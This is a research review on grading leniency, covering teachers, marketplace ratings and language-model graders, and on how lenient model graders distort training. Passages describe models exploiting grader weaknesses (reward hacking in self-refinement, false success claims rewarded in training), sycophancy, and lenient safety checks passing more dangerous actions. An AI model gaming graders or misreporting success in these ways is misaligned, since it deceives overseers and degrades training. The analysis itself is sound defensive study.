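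The researchers summarised each grader's reaction with a single number, γ (gamma). In their statistical model, seeing the other responses changes the grader's underlying score for an answer by

γ × d

where d is 1 if all the other responses are correct, 0 if they are split and −1 if they are all wrong. On questions about common misconceptions, γ was 0.64 for Mistral 7B, which rated an answer higher alongside correct responses and lower alongside wrong ones. It was close to zero for Qwen 2.5 7B and negative for the other four graders, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini. Those four may have been judging by contrast, so that the same answer looked worse beside good responses and better beside bad ones.

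This formula can't show whether seeing a discussion makes graders more generous overall. A grader that added half a point whenever it saw other responses would do so in all three conditions, but the formula requires grades to stay the same when the responses are split and to change in opposite directions in the other two conditions. The study does show that the context affects grades and can push different graders in opposite directions.

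### Does a friendly history make a grader kinder?

Almost no one appears to have tested how a model marks someone's work after building rapport with them through friendly conversation. The closest experiments concern advice. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 people use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 messages each. Five models then responded to descriptions of personal conflicts, with or without information about one of these users. The researchers measured how often the models avoided saying that the person asking had done anything wrong.

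A stored user profile, like the ones many chatbots keep as memory, increased this kind of agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or GPT-5.1, but Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when it was given the user's actual conversations.

Some of this effect may come from having any long conversation in context, rather than from familiarity with the user. Artificial conversations with no real user also made Llama 4 Scout 15% more agreeable and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9% more agreeable. Grading also differs from giving advice because it follows a mark scheme and judges an essay rather than a person's behaviour.

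The personality a developer gives a model could matter as much as the model's history with the user. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several personas while a user repeatedly supported a wrong answer. A strongly sycophantic persona first changed its answer within the first two turns in 2,728 cases, and an "objective" one did so in 923. The test used factual questions, not grading, but it suggests that a tutor designed to be warm and encouraging might be a poor choice to mark its own students' work.

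An experiment could test whether rapport raises grades by having a model mark the same essay after a warm conversation, after a neutral one of the same length, and after none. It would attribute the essay to the person in the conversation in some trials and to a stranger in others. Rapport should raise the mark only for the person the model talked to. If long or cheerful conversations raise marks in general, the stranger's mark should rise too.

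One study of real students compares grading during a conversation with grading afterwards. Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, built a written version of an oral exam for a course on AI. One model interviewed the student while a second, hidden from the student, followed the conversation, guided the questions and graded the answers. The hidden grader gave the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while Claude Fable 5, which read the finished transcripts, gave it to two.

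The difference came mainly from how the models graded, since GPT-5.2, which produced the original grades, also disagreed with about two-thirds of them when it reread the transcripts. The original grades were not clearly wrong, because on a sample of ten transcripts they fell between the two instructors' grades, at the lenient end.

This fits the prediction that graders are more generous during a conversation, but friendliness is probably not the reason. Challen and Zilles think the live grader gave students too much credit for points that the interviewer's questions had drawn out of them. They tested this with a simulated student who knew everything but offered only one fact per question, so it should have received at most the second-highest of four grades. The live grader gave it the highest grade, while a grader that read the transcript afterwards gave it the third-highest.

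## Do model graders become more lenient over time?

Human graders change their standards over time, but they don't always become more lenient. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated how severe a group of essay markers was in five successive periods. The markers drifted towards the average, which suggests that harsh markers became milder and generous ones stricter. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that, across three rounds of testing, essay markers became slightly harsher on some aspects of writing and moderately more lenient on others. The total effect was less than one point on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points.

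The order of the work can also affect scores. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 people each scored the same five items in different orders. The two weakest items scored lower when they came later, while the best scored slightly higher. People seem to avoid extreme scores until they have seen the other items. This spreads out later scores without making them more generous overall.

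These findings give little support to the sixth prediction, that grades for the same work will rise over time. The strongest evidence for it in human raters comes from online marketplaces, where customers rate the people they hire.

### Why marketplace ratings rise

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a site where employers hire freelancers for jobs such as programming and then rate them from 1 to 5 stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Ratings also rose in four other marketplaces.

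Some of the rise in ratings could reflect better work. To find out how much, Filippas and colleagues used early reviews to learn which words went with which ratings, then predicted later ratings from the words alone. The actual ratings rose much more than the predicted ones. They estimated that inflation caused more than half of the rise over six years. For example, employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015.

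Employers also gave private ratings that the freelancers never saw. The average private rating fell while the average public rating for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire someone again, 28.4% publicly gave that person at least four stars.

Employers' reluctance to harm freelancers explains why public ratings are generous, but not why they keep rising. Filippas and colleagues argue that a bad rating becomes more harmful as the average rises. Three stars is slightly below normal when the average is 3.74, but can make a freelancer look like one of the worst on the site when the average is 4.85. An employer who wants to avoid that harm now has to give four stars, which raises the average further. In their mathematical model, this continues until ratings settle at an inflated level.

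A change in the site's rules supports this account. After collecting private ratings for ten months, the site began publishing each freelancer's average, in batches that hid who had given which score. Private ratings immediately began to rise, while the tone of written reviews changed little. Employers had little reason to fear retaliation, so they were probably trying to protect the freelancers' prospects, as New York's teachers seem to have done for students who had narrowly failed.

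*Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) describes a later test of new rating questions on the same site. Average ratings didn't noticeably inflate during the test, but clients who rated many jobs may have been giving ratings a full point higher by their 100th rating. New clients kept the overall average down because they hadn't yet become more lenient.

A model that grades each piece of work in a new conversation has no record of the grades it gave before, like a client giving a first rating. Its parameters also stay fixed, so it can't learn from experience that people now consider three stars a bad rating. Its grades for the same essay may vary because models usually choose their words with some randomness, but the average grade over many attempts won't change over time. Grades can still rise if someone replaces the model or changes its instructions, if the work changes, if the conversation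 contains earlier grades, or if the people or models producing the work adapt it to the grader.

### Do newer models grade more generously?

Developers often replace a grader when a newer model comes out. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian practice essays. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared five pairs on research proposals adapted from machine learning conference submissions. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested one replacement on two sets of material, one of them summaries. The table shows how the average grade for the same work changed, with a plus sign where the newer model was more lenient. The figures for research proposals are in standard deviations (SD) and come from a test set of 48.

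| Older and newer grader | Work graded | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | Essays | +45 points of 1,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | −133 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Essays | −19 points |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | Essays | +125 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | Essays | −71 points |
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Research proposals | +0.31 SD |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Research proposals | −0.30 SD |
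| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | Research proposals | +0.65 SD |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Research proposals | −0.45 SD |
| DeepSeek flash to pro | Research proposals | +0.42 SD |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash | Summaries and other text | +0.03 to +0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Six replacements were more lenient and five were harsher, so there is no clear trend. If 90% of replacements made graders more lenient, a random set of eleven would include six or fewer more lenient ones only about three times in 1,000. If the true share were 70%, that would happen about one time in five, so a weaker trend remains possible. The set also mixes two kinds of replacement, because the DeepSeek and Gemini graders changed product line as well as version.

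Successive updates can also shift leniency in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet became 45 points more lenient with one update and 133 points harsher with the next. If a school switched from version 4.5 to 4.6, its students' marks would fall by 0.74 standard deviations even if their writing had not changed.

There may be no trend because each new version corrects different faults in the old one. Zhang and Yang found that Qwen 3.5 underrated sound proposals and its successor was more lenient, while Gemma 3 overrated flawed ones and its successor was harsher on them. But in Sunkavalli's study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was further from the human markers' standard than version 4.5 and agreed with them less.

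Newer models might also grade differently because they know more about the subject. Zhang and Yang tested this by giving the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Lists of irrelevant facts narrowed it by at least as much.

A small change in a model's average grade can hide larger changes in how it grades. On a broader set of 220 proposals, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations harsher than Gemma 3, a difference that could be due to chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This looks more like an improvement in telling good proposals from bad ones than a change in overall severity.

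Mistral Small 3.2 had the opposite problem. It was more lenient on average but gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still listed more faults in flawed proposals than in sound ones and wrote specific comments on each, but its scores hardly reflected them. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the variation. On code reviews, the same update made the grader 0.79 standard deviations more lenient without bunching its scores together. The effect of an update on one kind of work is therefore a poor predictor of its effect on another.

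Replacing a grader with a newer version can also change which work ranks highest. For the three open models, Zhang and Yang compared the top 30% of proposals chosen by the old and new versions, and found that between 37% and 59% of the selection changed. Some of this change is random, because a grader's selection also varies when it scores the same proposals twice. Switching versions changed more of the selection than repeat runs did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

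*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) examined whether newer or larger graders are more accurate. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%, but four successive releases of MiniMax M2 hardly differed. In most of the tests, the grader chose the better of two answers. It couldn't be lenient to both, so these results don't show whether newer graders are more generous.

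### When the work changes

A grader can also seem to become more or less lenient when the work it grades changes. In the earlier example, a grader that passed most wrong answers inflated a weak model's score far more than a strong one's. If a developer improved the weak model until it matched the strong one, most of the inflation would disappear, even though the grader would be just as lenient towards wrong answers.

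Better models may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, as GPT-5 did in the coding study by Pombal and colleagues. If the grader passed 90% of the improved model's wrong answers instead of 75%, it would overstate the score by about 3 points instead of 2. Whether inflation grows or shrinks as models improve depends on how many mistakes they still make and how hard those mistakes are to detect.

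Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, tested what happens when the work being graded changes suddenly. Their graders scored 500 turns from conversations with shopping chatbots for bias, toxicity and personalisation. People had already scored these conversations from 1 to 5. After turn 214, the researchers switched to conversations with a different pattern of human scores. Software rewrote the graders' instructions at intervals to bring their scores closer to the human ones.

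On streams that began with low-scoring conversations, rewriting GPT-5.4 nano's scoring guide at first cut its average error to 54% below its error with the original instructions. Just after the streams moved on from those conversations, its error was 8% higher than with the original instructions, probably because the revised guide had become too specialised for the earlier conversations. By the end, after further rewriting, its error was 32% lower than with the original instructions.

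Kleinkop and colleagues measured the size of the errors but not their direction, so the grader could have become too generous or too harsh. They also supplied a human score for every conversation, so the experiment couldn't test whether a grader becomes more lenient when developers revise it mainly in response to complaints about low grades.

### When the grader sees earlier grades

A model that marks many pieces of work in one conversation can see what it wrote about earlier ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, used Grok 4.1 Fast to mark 50 reports by software engineering students, either in separate conversations or one after another in a single conversation with the full history kept. The grades differed significantly between the two methods, and the students' ranking changed.

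The study doesn't report whether the longer conversation made the grades higher or lower. The researchers describe a drift away from human standards, based partly on how well the model identified the reports that people had graded lowest. The model placed 41.7% of these in its own bottom fifth when it marked each report separately. When it marked them in one conversation, it placed 33.3% or 25.0% there, depending on the order. These percentages match five, four and three reports out of 12, so the difference could easily be chance.

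Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied the direction of the effect with eight models and 20 fixed texts. The models scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, under three sets of instructions:

- The first gave no history.
- The second described the text as a revision.
- The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had chosen at random from below the pass mark.

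Seven of the eight models gave lower average scores with the third set than with the first. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. A record of earlier failure therefore makes most of these graders harsher, but the study didn't test whether a high earlier score makes them more lenient.

For one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave an average score of 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the text was called a revision and 4.36 when an earlier score was included. The value of the earlier score made almost no difference. Anchoring is the tendency to move an estimate towards a number one has just seen. If it were the only cause of the drop, an earlier score of 1.0 should have lowered the new score more than an earlier score of 3.9. The model may have been responding to the text's earlier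 failure rather than to the number.

For a text summary, however, the number did matter. Each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27 points. The results roughly follow the formula

new score = 3.16 + 0.27 × earlier score

Suppose a grader that follows this formula marks the same summary repeatedly and sees only its latest score each time. If the first score is 1.0, the next ones are about 3.4, 4.1 and 4.2, and the scores settle at about 4.3, close to the 4.25 that GPT-4.1 gave without any history. The scores level off because a one-point increase in one score raises the next by only about a quarter of a point. The researchers tested earlier scores only up to 3.9, so this calculation assumes the same pattern holds above that.

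Seeing an earlier verdict can also make a grader less likely to correct a mistake. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 review another model's decisions about whether marketing messages followed the rules. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the other model's mistakes when it couldn't see the wrong label, but only 11.3% when it could. A mistaken approval could therefore survive a second review even if the reviewing model had not become more lenient in general.

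### When the work adapts to the grader

Grades can rise without better work, most clearly when someone uses the grades to guide revisions. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had a language model revise essays repeatedly using a model grader's feedback. The grader's scores rose over the rounds while human scores fell. The models' parameters stayed the same throughout.

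The grader in such a loop doesn't have to change its standard. Every grader makes errors, and choosing work by its grade also selects errors in the work's favour. Suppose

grade = true quality + grader's error

and that quality and error are independent and vary equally, each with a standard deviation of 1. A writer who produces 16 drafts and keeps the one with the highest grade will, on average, have a draft graded 2.5 points above the mean. Its true quality will be only 1.25 points above the mean, and the other 1.25 points will be error.

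In this example the work still improves, but by half as much as the grades do. If the writer then learns what causes the grader's errors, the result can be worse. For example, if a grader overvalues confident language, a writer can keep adding it after running out of real improvements, until human readers find the essay unpleasant. The grader may give the first draft the same mark as before, but it gives later drafts higher grades even though they are no better.

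Zhang and Yang found much less evidence of this problem in a newer experiment. They had a model revise 40 research proposals over six rounds using a grader's feedback. The grader read each version in a fresh conversation, and its scores rose by 0.30 standard deviations. For 20 of the proposals, they also made general revisions without this feedback, then had a model from another family score both versions. The versions revised with feedback scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher (95% confidence interval: −0.17 to 0.30).

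This suggests that the revisions had not exploited weaknesses specific to one grader, although the experiment could have missed a small effect. The second grader was also a language model, however, so it might have had the same weaknesses as the first. Human scores would have been a better test of whether the proposals improved. The results may also differ from those of the essay experiment partly because there was no shared conversation.

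The risk should be greater in self-rewarding training, in which a model grades its own answers and learns from those it graded highly. If the model overvalues confident answers, it will train itself to write more of them. Training also changes the model's parameters, so its grading standard can change along with its writing. If the model knows it is grading its own work, self-attribution bias could add to the effect. An answer key or regular human grading could show whether the answers were improving when the model's own rising scores could not.

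### Telling a changed grader from a changed product

A company that uses a model to grade its chatbot's answers may see the average score fall from week to week. The chatbot may have become worse, or the grader's provider may have updated it. Li separates these explanations with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these answers, so if the grader's scores for them change, the grader has changed.

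The method works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, the grader scores the fixed answers. The average gap between its scores and the human ones is the baseline.
2. While it grades new answers, the grader also re-scores a randomly chosen fixed answer at regular intervals.
3. One alarm sounds if scores for new answers fall too far, and another sounds if the gap on the fixed answers moves in either direction.
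4. If the second alarm sounds first, or soon enough after the first, the method blames the grader. If only the first alarm sounds, or the second comes much later, it blames the chatbot.

The method has to wait after the first alarm because a harsher grader also lowers the scores for new answers, which may set off that alarm before the grader has re-scored enough of the fixed answers to reveal the cause.

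A common way to decide when to sound an alarm is to run a statistical test with a 5% error rate after every new score. But each test can produce a false alarm, so the chance of at least one grows with the number of tests. In Li's experiments, this approach raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alarms instead work like a gambler who starts with a stake of 1 and bets that the grader has changed. For a bet that it has become more lenient, the stake after each re-scoring is

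new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (current gap − baseline gap))

Here λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results, and the gaps are on a scale from 0 to 1. If the grader has not changed, the stake doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the monitoring lasts. With one bet on leniency and another on harshness, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

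If the grader becomes more lenient and the gap rises by 0.05, then with λ at 1 the stake would grow by 5% with each re-scoring and reach 40 after about 76. Real gaps vary from answer to answer, so reaching 40 would usually take longer.

Li tested the method on the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and it correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. In a second test, Li made the grader's instructions stricter, which also lowered the scores for new answers. The method identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on one set of material and in all 240 runs on the summaries.

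Detecting a smaller change between graders requires re-scoring more answers. Sunkavalli found that marking the same 20 essays with the old and new graders would detect four of the five replacements at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change between versions of Claude Opus required about 100 essays. If the difference between the two graders' marks has a standard deviation of 47 points across essays, the average difference has a standard error of about 10.5 points with 20 essays and 4.7 points with 100, which makes a 19-point change much easier to detect with the larger sample.

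The fixed answers also need to resemble the work the grader normally receives. In Zhang and Yang's study, the change from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 looked nearly three times as large on the 48 test proposals as on the broader set. Li's method also can't separate two changes that happen together, because it attributes the change to the grader whenever both alarms go off close enough together.

Even a well-chosen fixed set of answers can't reveal inflation if the chatbot learns to exploit a grader that stays the same. The grader's scores for the old answers would not change. Its scores for new answers would rise, but the first alarm responds only to a fall. To detect this inflation, people would have to keep scoring some of the chatbot's new answers.

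## What does a lenient grader do to those it grades?

Students decide how much to study partly based on what a good grade requires, and training makes a language model more likely to give the kinds of answers its grader scores highly. A lenient grader can therefore affect later work as well as the record of past work.

### How hard students work

Economic theory doesn't predict whether strict grading helps students. As Morrill explains, an A that is too easy requires no work, while one that is too hard may not be worth the effort. Sievertsen describes a model by Zubrickas in which lenient grading motivates weaker students but reduces the motivation of the strongest.

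*Real Costs of Nominal Grade Inflation?* (Babcock, 2010) used 12 terms of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, to examine how study time varied with the grades students expected. It compared classes in the same course with the same instructor, so the result doesn't simply reflect easy subjects or easy-going instructors. It estimated that average study time would be about 50% lower in a class that expected an A than in one that expected a C.

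Students studied less when expected grades were higher, and their classmates' expected grades explained this better than their own did. That is consistent with the cause being the grading standard for the whole class, since one student may expect an A because they are good at the subject. More study also tends to raise grades, which works against the pattern, so the true effect may be larger. However, the comparison doesn't isolate lenient marking, because harder exams in one term would also lower expected grades and make students work more.

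### Learning and later earnings

*High Grading Standards Improve Student Performance* (Figlio and Lucas, 2004) studied learning directly, using four years of records from Alachua County, Florida, on pupils in grades 3 to 5, with about 1,800 in each grade every year. The study measured how generous each teacher was by comparing letter grades with results on a state test, which had five matching levels. It used a separate national test to measure how much the pupils had learned.

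Pupils changed teachers each year, so Figlio and Lucas could follow the same child from an easy grader to a tough one or the reverse. Moving to a tough grader was associated with more than half a year's extra progress in reading and maths. The estimated effect was negative for fewer than 1% of pupils, and none of those negative estimates was significant.

Parents' help may explain part of this benefit. Figlio and Lucas surveyed parents who had one child in fourth grade and another in fifth. Parents spent an estimated 60% more time helping with homework when a child's teacher was tougher than 75% of teachers than they spent helping a sibling whose teacher was tougher than only 25%. Tough teachers assigned only about 10% more homework. Generous grades may therefore keep parents from noticing a problem they would otherwise help to fix.

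In *Making the Grade*, Gershenson, Holt and Tyner (2022) studied 365,004 students and 4,455 algebra teachers in North Carolina. They classed teachers as tough if their students did better on the state exam than other students with the same course grade. Within the same school, grade level and year, students whose teacher was one standard deviation tougher scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on the exam. Smaller gains remained in maths courses one and two years later.

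This measure of toughness can count good teaching as strict grading. Suppose two teachers grade alike, but one prepares students better for the state exam. That teacher's B students will get higher exam scores, so the teacher will look like a tougher grader. Gershenson and colleagues calculated toughness from each teacher's students in other years, but that doesn't rule this out, because a good teacher is usually good every year.

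Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026), in *Easy A's, Less Pay*, found that this is a serious problem. When they recreated the measures from both earlier studies, the correlation with how much each teacher raised test scores was 0.76 in Los Angeles and 0.67 in Maryland.

Denning and colleagues measured leniency by predicting each student's grade from current exam scores, past scores and past grades. Teachers counted as lenient if they gave higher grades than predicted. A second measure was how much more often a teacher passed students than their records predicted. The data included 868,217 high school students in Los Angeles and 801,899 in Maryland, where the researchers could also follow students into college and work.

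The table shows the effect of spending one year with maths and English teachers who were, on average, one standard deviation more lenient. Each column holds the other kind of leniency constant, along with the teachers' effects on test scores and behaviour.

| Outcome | General leniency | Leniency about passing |
|---|---|---|
| Next maths score, Los Angeles | −0.024 SD | no clear effect |
| Repeating a year, Los Angeles | no clear effect | −1.2 points |
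| Graduating within five years, Los Angeles | −0.8 points | +0.5 points |
| Graduating within five years, Maryland | −0.1 points | +0.2 points |
| Annual earnings one year after high school | −$56 | +$40 |
| Annual earnings six years after high school | −$145 | no clear effect |

General leniency seems to reduce learning, while leniency about passing keeps some students from dropping out. The evidence for reduced learning is weaker in Maryland, where general leniency had no clear effect on later maths scores and lowered English scores by only 0.008 standard deviations. Leniency about passing also slightly reduced the share of students who completed a bachelor's degree.

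In Los Angeles, the two kinds of leniency had a correlation of 0.86, so most teachers who were lenient in one way were lenient in the other. A teacher one standard deviation above average on both would lower the graduation rate by about 0.3 points. The high correlation also makes the two effects hard to estimate separately.

The loss of $145 is only about 0.8% of average earnings six years after high school, but one teacher affects many students. Denning and colleagues estimate that a teacher one standard deviation more lenient costs each year's students $213,872 in lifetime earnings. They applied a loss of about 0.9% to lifetime earnings of $522,000 per student, halved the result because the estimate covers two teachers, and multiplied by 92 students. The total, roughly $2,300 per student, assumes that a loss observed over six years continues for a whole career.

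### Why did leniency look better in Chicago?

McKenzie and Allensworth (2025), in *Variability in the Grades Teachers Give*, reached a more favourable result. They followed students who started ninth grade in Chicago's public schools between 2011 and 2017, and defined a teacher's leniency as

leniency = effect on ninth-grade grades − effect on the same students' tenth-grade grades in that subject

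Suppose the district average is 3.0 in both years. If one teacher's students average 3.5 in ninth grade and 3.0 in tenth, the extra half point counts as leniency. McKenzie and Allensworth treat the teacher's effect on tenth-grade grades as a measure of how well the teacher prepared students.

Among teachers who prepared students equally well, those who were one standard deviation more lenient raised their students' final grade average by 0.064 points and their graduation rate by 0.4 percentage points. The effect on graduation is close to what the other study found for leniency about passing. McKenzie and Allensworth didn't separate leniency about passing from general leniency, so the lenient teachers in their study may have helped mainly by failing fewer students.

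The final grade average also includes the lenient teacher's own grade, which was 0.29 points higher. If the average covers about 16 year-long courses, that grade alone would account for about 0.018 of the 0.064 points.

Another difference is that holding preparation constant can hide harm to learning. If leniency makes students work less in ninth grade, their tenth-grade grades may fall. The formula then counts those lower grades as worse preparation, so the comparison leaves this harm out of the effect of leniency. Denning and colleagues' estimates may have the same problem in a milder form, since they hold constant each teacher's effect on test scores. Without that adjustment, general leniency was associated with a fall of 0.055 standard deviations in the next maths score in Los Angeles, instead of 0.024.

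The Chicago benefits also shrank when McKenzie and Allensworth removed differences between schools. The effect on graduation was then close to zero, and leniency slightly lowered tenth-grade grades and scores on the ACT, a college entrance test. The final grade average was still 0.019 points higher, but the lenient grade itself could account for about 0.015 of that. Adjusting for schools may remove too much, because many schools had only one or two ninth-grade teachers in a subject.

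The two studies therefore disagree less than their headlines suggest. A lenient grade can help a student who is close to failing, but neither study gives good evidence that general leniency improves learning.

### How grades change a model in training

A language model doesn't study less because it expects an A. The effect of leniency depends on how the training method turns scores into changes in the model. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and the method calculates a training signal for each:

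signal = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

A positive signal makes the model more likely to write similar answers, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose four answers deserve 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is 2.24, so the best answer gets a signal of (8 − 5) ÷ 2.24, or 1.34. The next table shows what different graders would do to the same four answers.

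| Grader | Scores | Signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2, 4, 6, 8 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Adds 2 to every score | 4, 6, 8, 10 | −1.34, −0.45, +0.45, +1.34 |
| Adds 5, up to a maximum of 10 | 7, 9, 10, 10 | −1.63, 0, +0.82, +0.82 |
| Gives every answer 10 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Adds 3 to the second answer only | 2, 7, 6, 8 | −1.65, +0.55, +0.11, +0.99 |

Adding 2 to every score changes nothing, because the average also rises by 2. Adding 5 would also be harmless if the scale had no top. But Sievertsen notes that grades, unlike prices, have an upper limit, so enough inflation gives work of different quality the same grade. Here the two best answers get equal signals, so training doesn't favor the better one. When every answer gets 10, the model learns nothing from the question.

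The last grader changes only one score, but it distorts the order of the answers the most. Perhaps the second answer flatters the user. It is worse than the third answer but gets a signal five times as large, whereas an accurate grader would have discouraged it.

Squeezing scores into a narrower range is less harmful than it looks, as long as it doesn't create ties. Scores of 6, 7, 8 and 9 produce the same signals as 2, 4, 6 and 8, because dividing by the standard deviation restores the gaps. Compression does harm when a grader uses so few marks that different answers get the same one, or when its random errors are as large as the remaining gaps.

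Dividing by the standard deviation can also exaggerate small errors. If a lenient grader gives three answers 9 and the fourth 10, the fourth gets a signal of 1.73, more than the best answer got from the accurate grader. If the extra point came from a confident phrase, training strongly encourages that phrase. Some versions of the method leave out the division, which avoids this problem but weakens the signals from a compressed scale.

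Some of the biases in earlier sections would cancel out in this kind of training, because all the answers in a group usually come from the same model and reach the grader with the same instructions. A label that names the author, or a warning about the consequences of a low score, does no harm if it raises every score in the group equally. The self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues found would not cancel out, because it favours faulty code over working code. A preference for flattery would not cancel out either, since some answers in a group may flatter and others may not.

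### Wrong passes and wrong fails

Many training tasks use a grader that only passes or fails each answer. Such a grader can pass a bad answer or fail a good one, and the harm each mistake does depends on how hard the questions are.

A lenient grader might pass every right answer and half of the wrong ones, while a harsh grader might pass half of the right answers and no wrong ones. Both are 50 percentage points more likely to pass a right answer than a wrong one. The table shows what each would pass out of 100 answers.

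| Question | Lenient grader passes | Harsh grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: 10 of 100 answers are right | 10 right, 45 wrong | 5 right, 0 wrong |
| Easy: 90 of 100 answers are right | 90 right, 5 wrong | 45 right, 0 wrong |

On the hard question, 82% of the answers the lenient grader passes are wrong, while on the easy question, 82% of the answers the harsh grader fails are right. The correlation between the grader's verdict and whether the answer is right is 0.30 for the lenient grader and 0.69 for the harsh one on the hard question, and these values are swapped on the easy question.

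Wrong passes should do more damage early in training, when the model gets most questions wrong, and wrong fails should matter more as it improves. If the mistakes are random, they mainly make learning slower and less steady. Lenient and harsh graders both still push the model in the right direction on average, because right answers pass more often than wrong ones.

Harsh graders have another drawback on hard questions. With eight answers in a group, an accurate grader would pass at least one in 57% of groups, but the harsh grader would in only 34%. In the other 66%, every answer fails and the model learns nothing. The lenient grader almost always passes some answers and fails others, but much of the difference in grades is noise.

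Real graders can be more unbalanced than these. If a grader had the error rates that Jain and colleagues found for typical graders of programming feedback, about 88% of the answers it passed on the hard question would be wrong. With the error rates of AceMath-7B-RM, the strict checker described earlier, the figure would be about 23%. These figures are calculations rather than training results, and a grader's error rates may change with the task or as the model learns.

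The two kinds of mistake differ more when they follow a pattern. For example, false claims of success often misled graders in *OSReward*. If a model made such a claim in only 1% of its answers, about 8% of groups of eight answers would still contain at least one, which gives a long training run many chances to reward it. If the false claim always passes while right answers pass 96% of the time, training will eventually favour the claim over solving the problem. The grader's scores would rise towards 100% as the model's real success rate fell.

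If a grader consistently passes a certain kind of wrong answer, the model can earn a reward without solving the problem. Consistently failing a certain kind of right answer is usually less dangerous. For example, if a checker rejects right answers in an unusual format, the model can learn to give them in a format that passes. It loses some variety, and perhaps some good methods, but it still has to solve the problem.

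### When the level of the grade matters

Raising every score by the same amount is harmless only when the training method compares answers with one another. Suppose a developer keeps the answers that score at least 7 and trains the next model to imitate them. With an accurate grader, the developer would keep only the last of the four answers in the earlier example. If the grader added 2 to every score, the developer would also keep the third, which deserves a 6.

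Uniform generosity can also affect GRPO if some scores in a group don't come from the grader. For example, a developer might give a fixed score of 5 whenever a model admits that it doesn't know the answer. With an accurate grader, a guess that deserves a 4 scores lower than the admission. A grader that adds 2 to everything it marks gives the same guess a 6, so the model learns to guess.

The risk is greatest when a grader approves actions. Suppose a safety check scores each action and blocks those below a fixed threshold, which lets 10% of dangerous actions through. If the scores of dangerous actions follow a bell curve and the grader raises every score by half a standard deviation, 22% will get through, even though the grader still ranks every action in the same order.

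A grader can therefore work well in training and still be unsafe to use for approving actions. GRPO removes any leniency that applies equally to all the answers in a group, so good training results don't show that the grader's scores are at the right level. A developer who wants to use the grader this way needs to test separately how many dangerous actions it approves.

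## Which remedies for grade inflation work on model graders?

Universities have tried to curb grade inflation by limiting grades, publishing averages and urging instructors to be stricter. Exam authorities have moved marking away from students' own teachers, and testing organisations correct marks statistically. Each remedy has a counterpart for model graders. Statistical correction against human marks has the best evidence, while telling a model to grade harshly often makes its grades less accurate.

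### Limits on high grades

In 2004, Wellesley College in Massachusetts capped the average grade in its introductory and intermediate courses at B+, or 3.33. *The Effects of an Anti-grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) studies the results. High-grading departments in the humanities and social sciences had to lower their grades, while science and economics departments already graded below the cap and so provide a comparison. Grades fell in the departments that had to comply, Inside Higher Ed reports, and the student newspaper article *Humanities, most social sciences grades fell by a sixth of a letter* (Rathod) puts the drop at about a sixth of a letter grade. American grades take about 17 years to rise by that much at their long-run rate.

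Princeton tried a target instead. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*, the share of A grades there rose from 30% in 1974 to 48% in 2003. The university then recommended that no more than 35% of each department's grades be in the A range (A-minus to A+). In 2005 the share was 39.3%.

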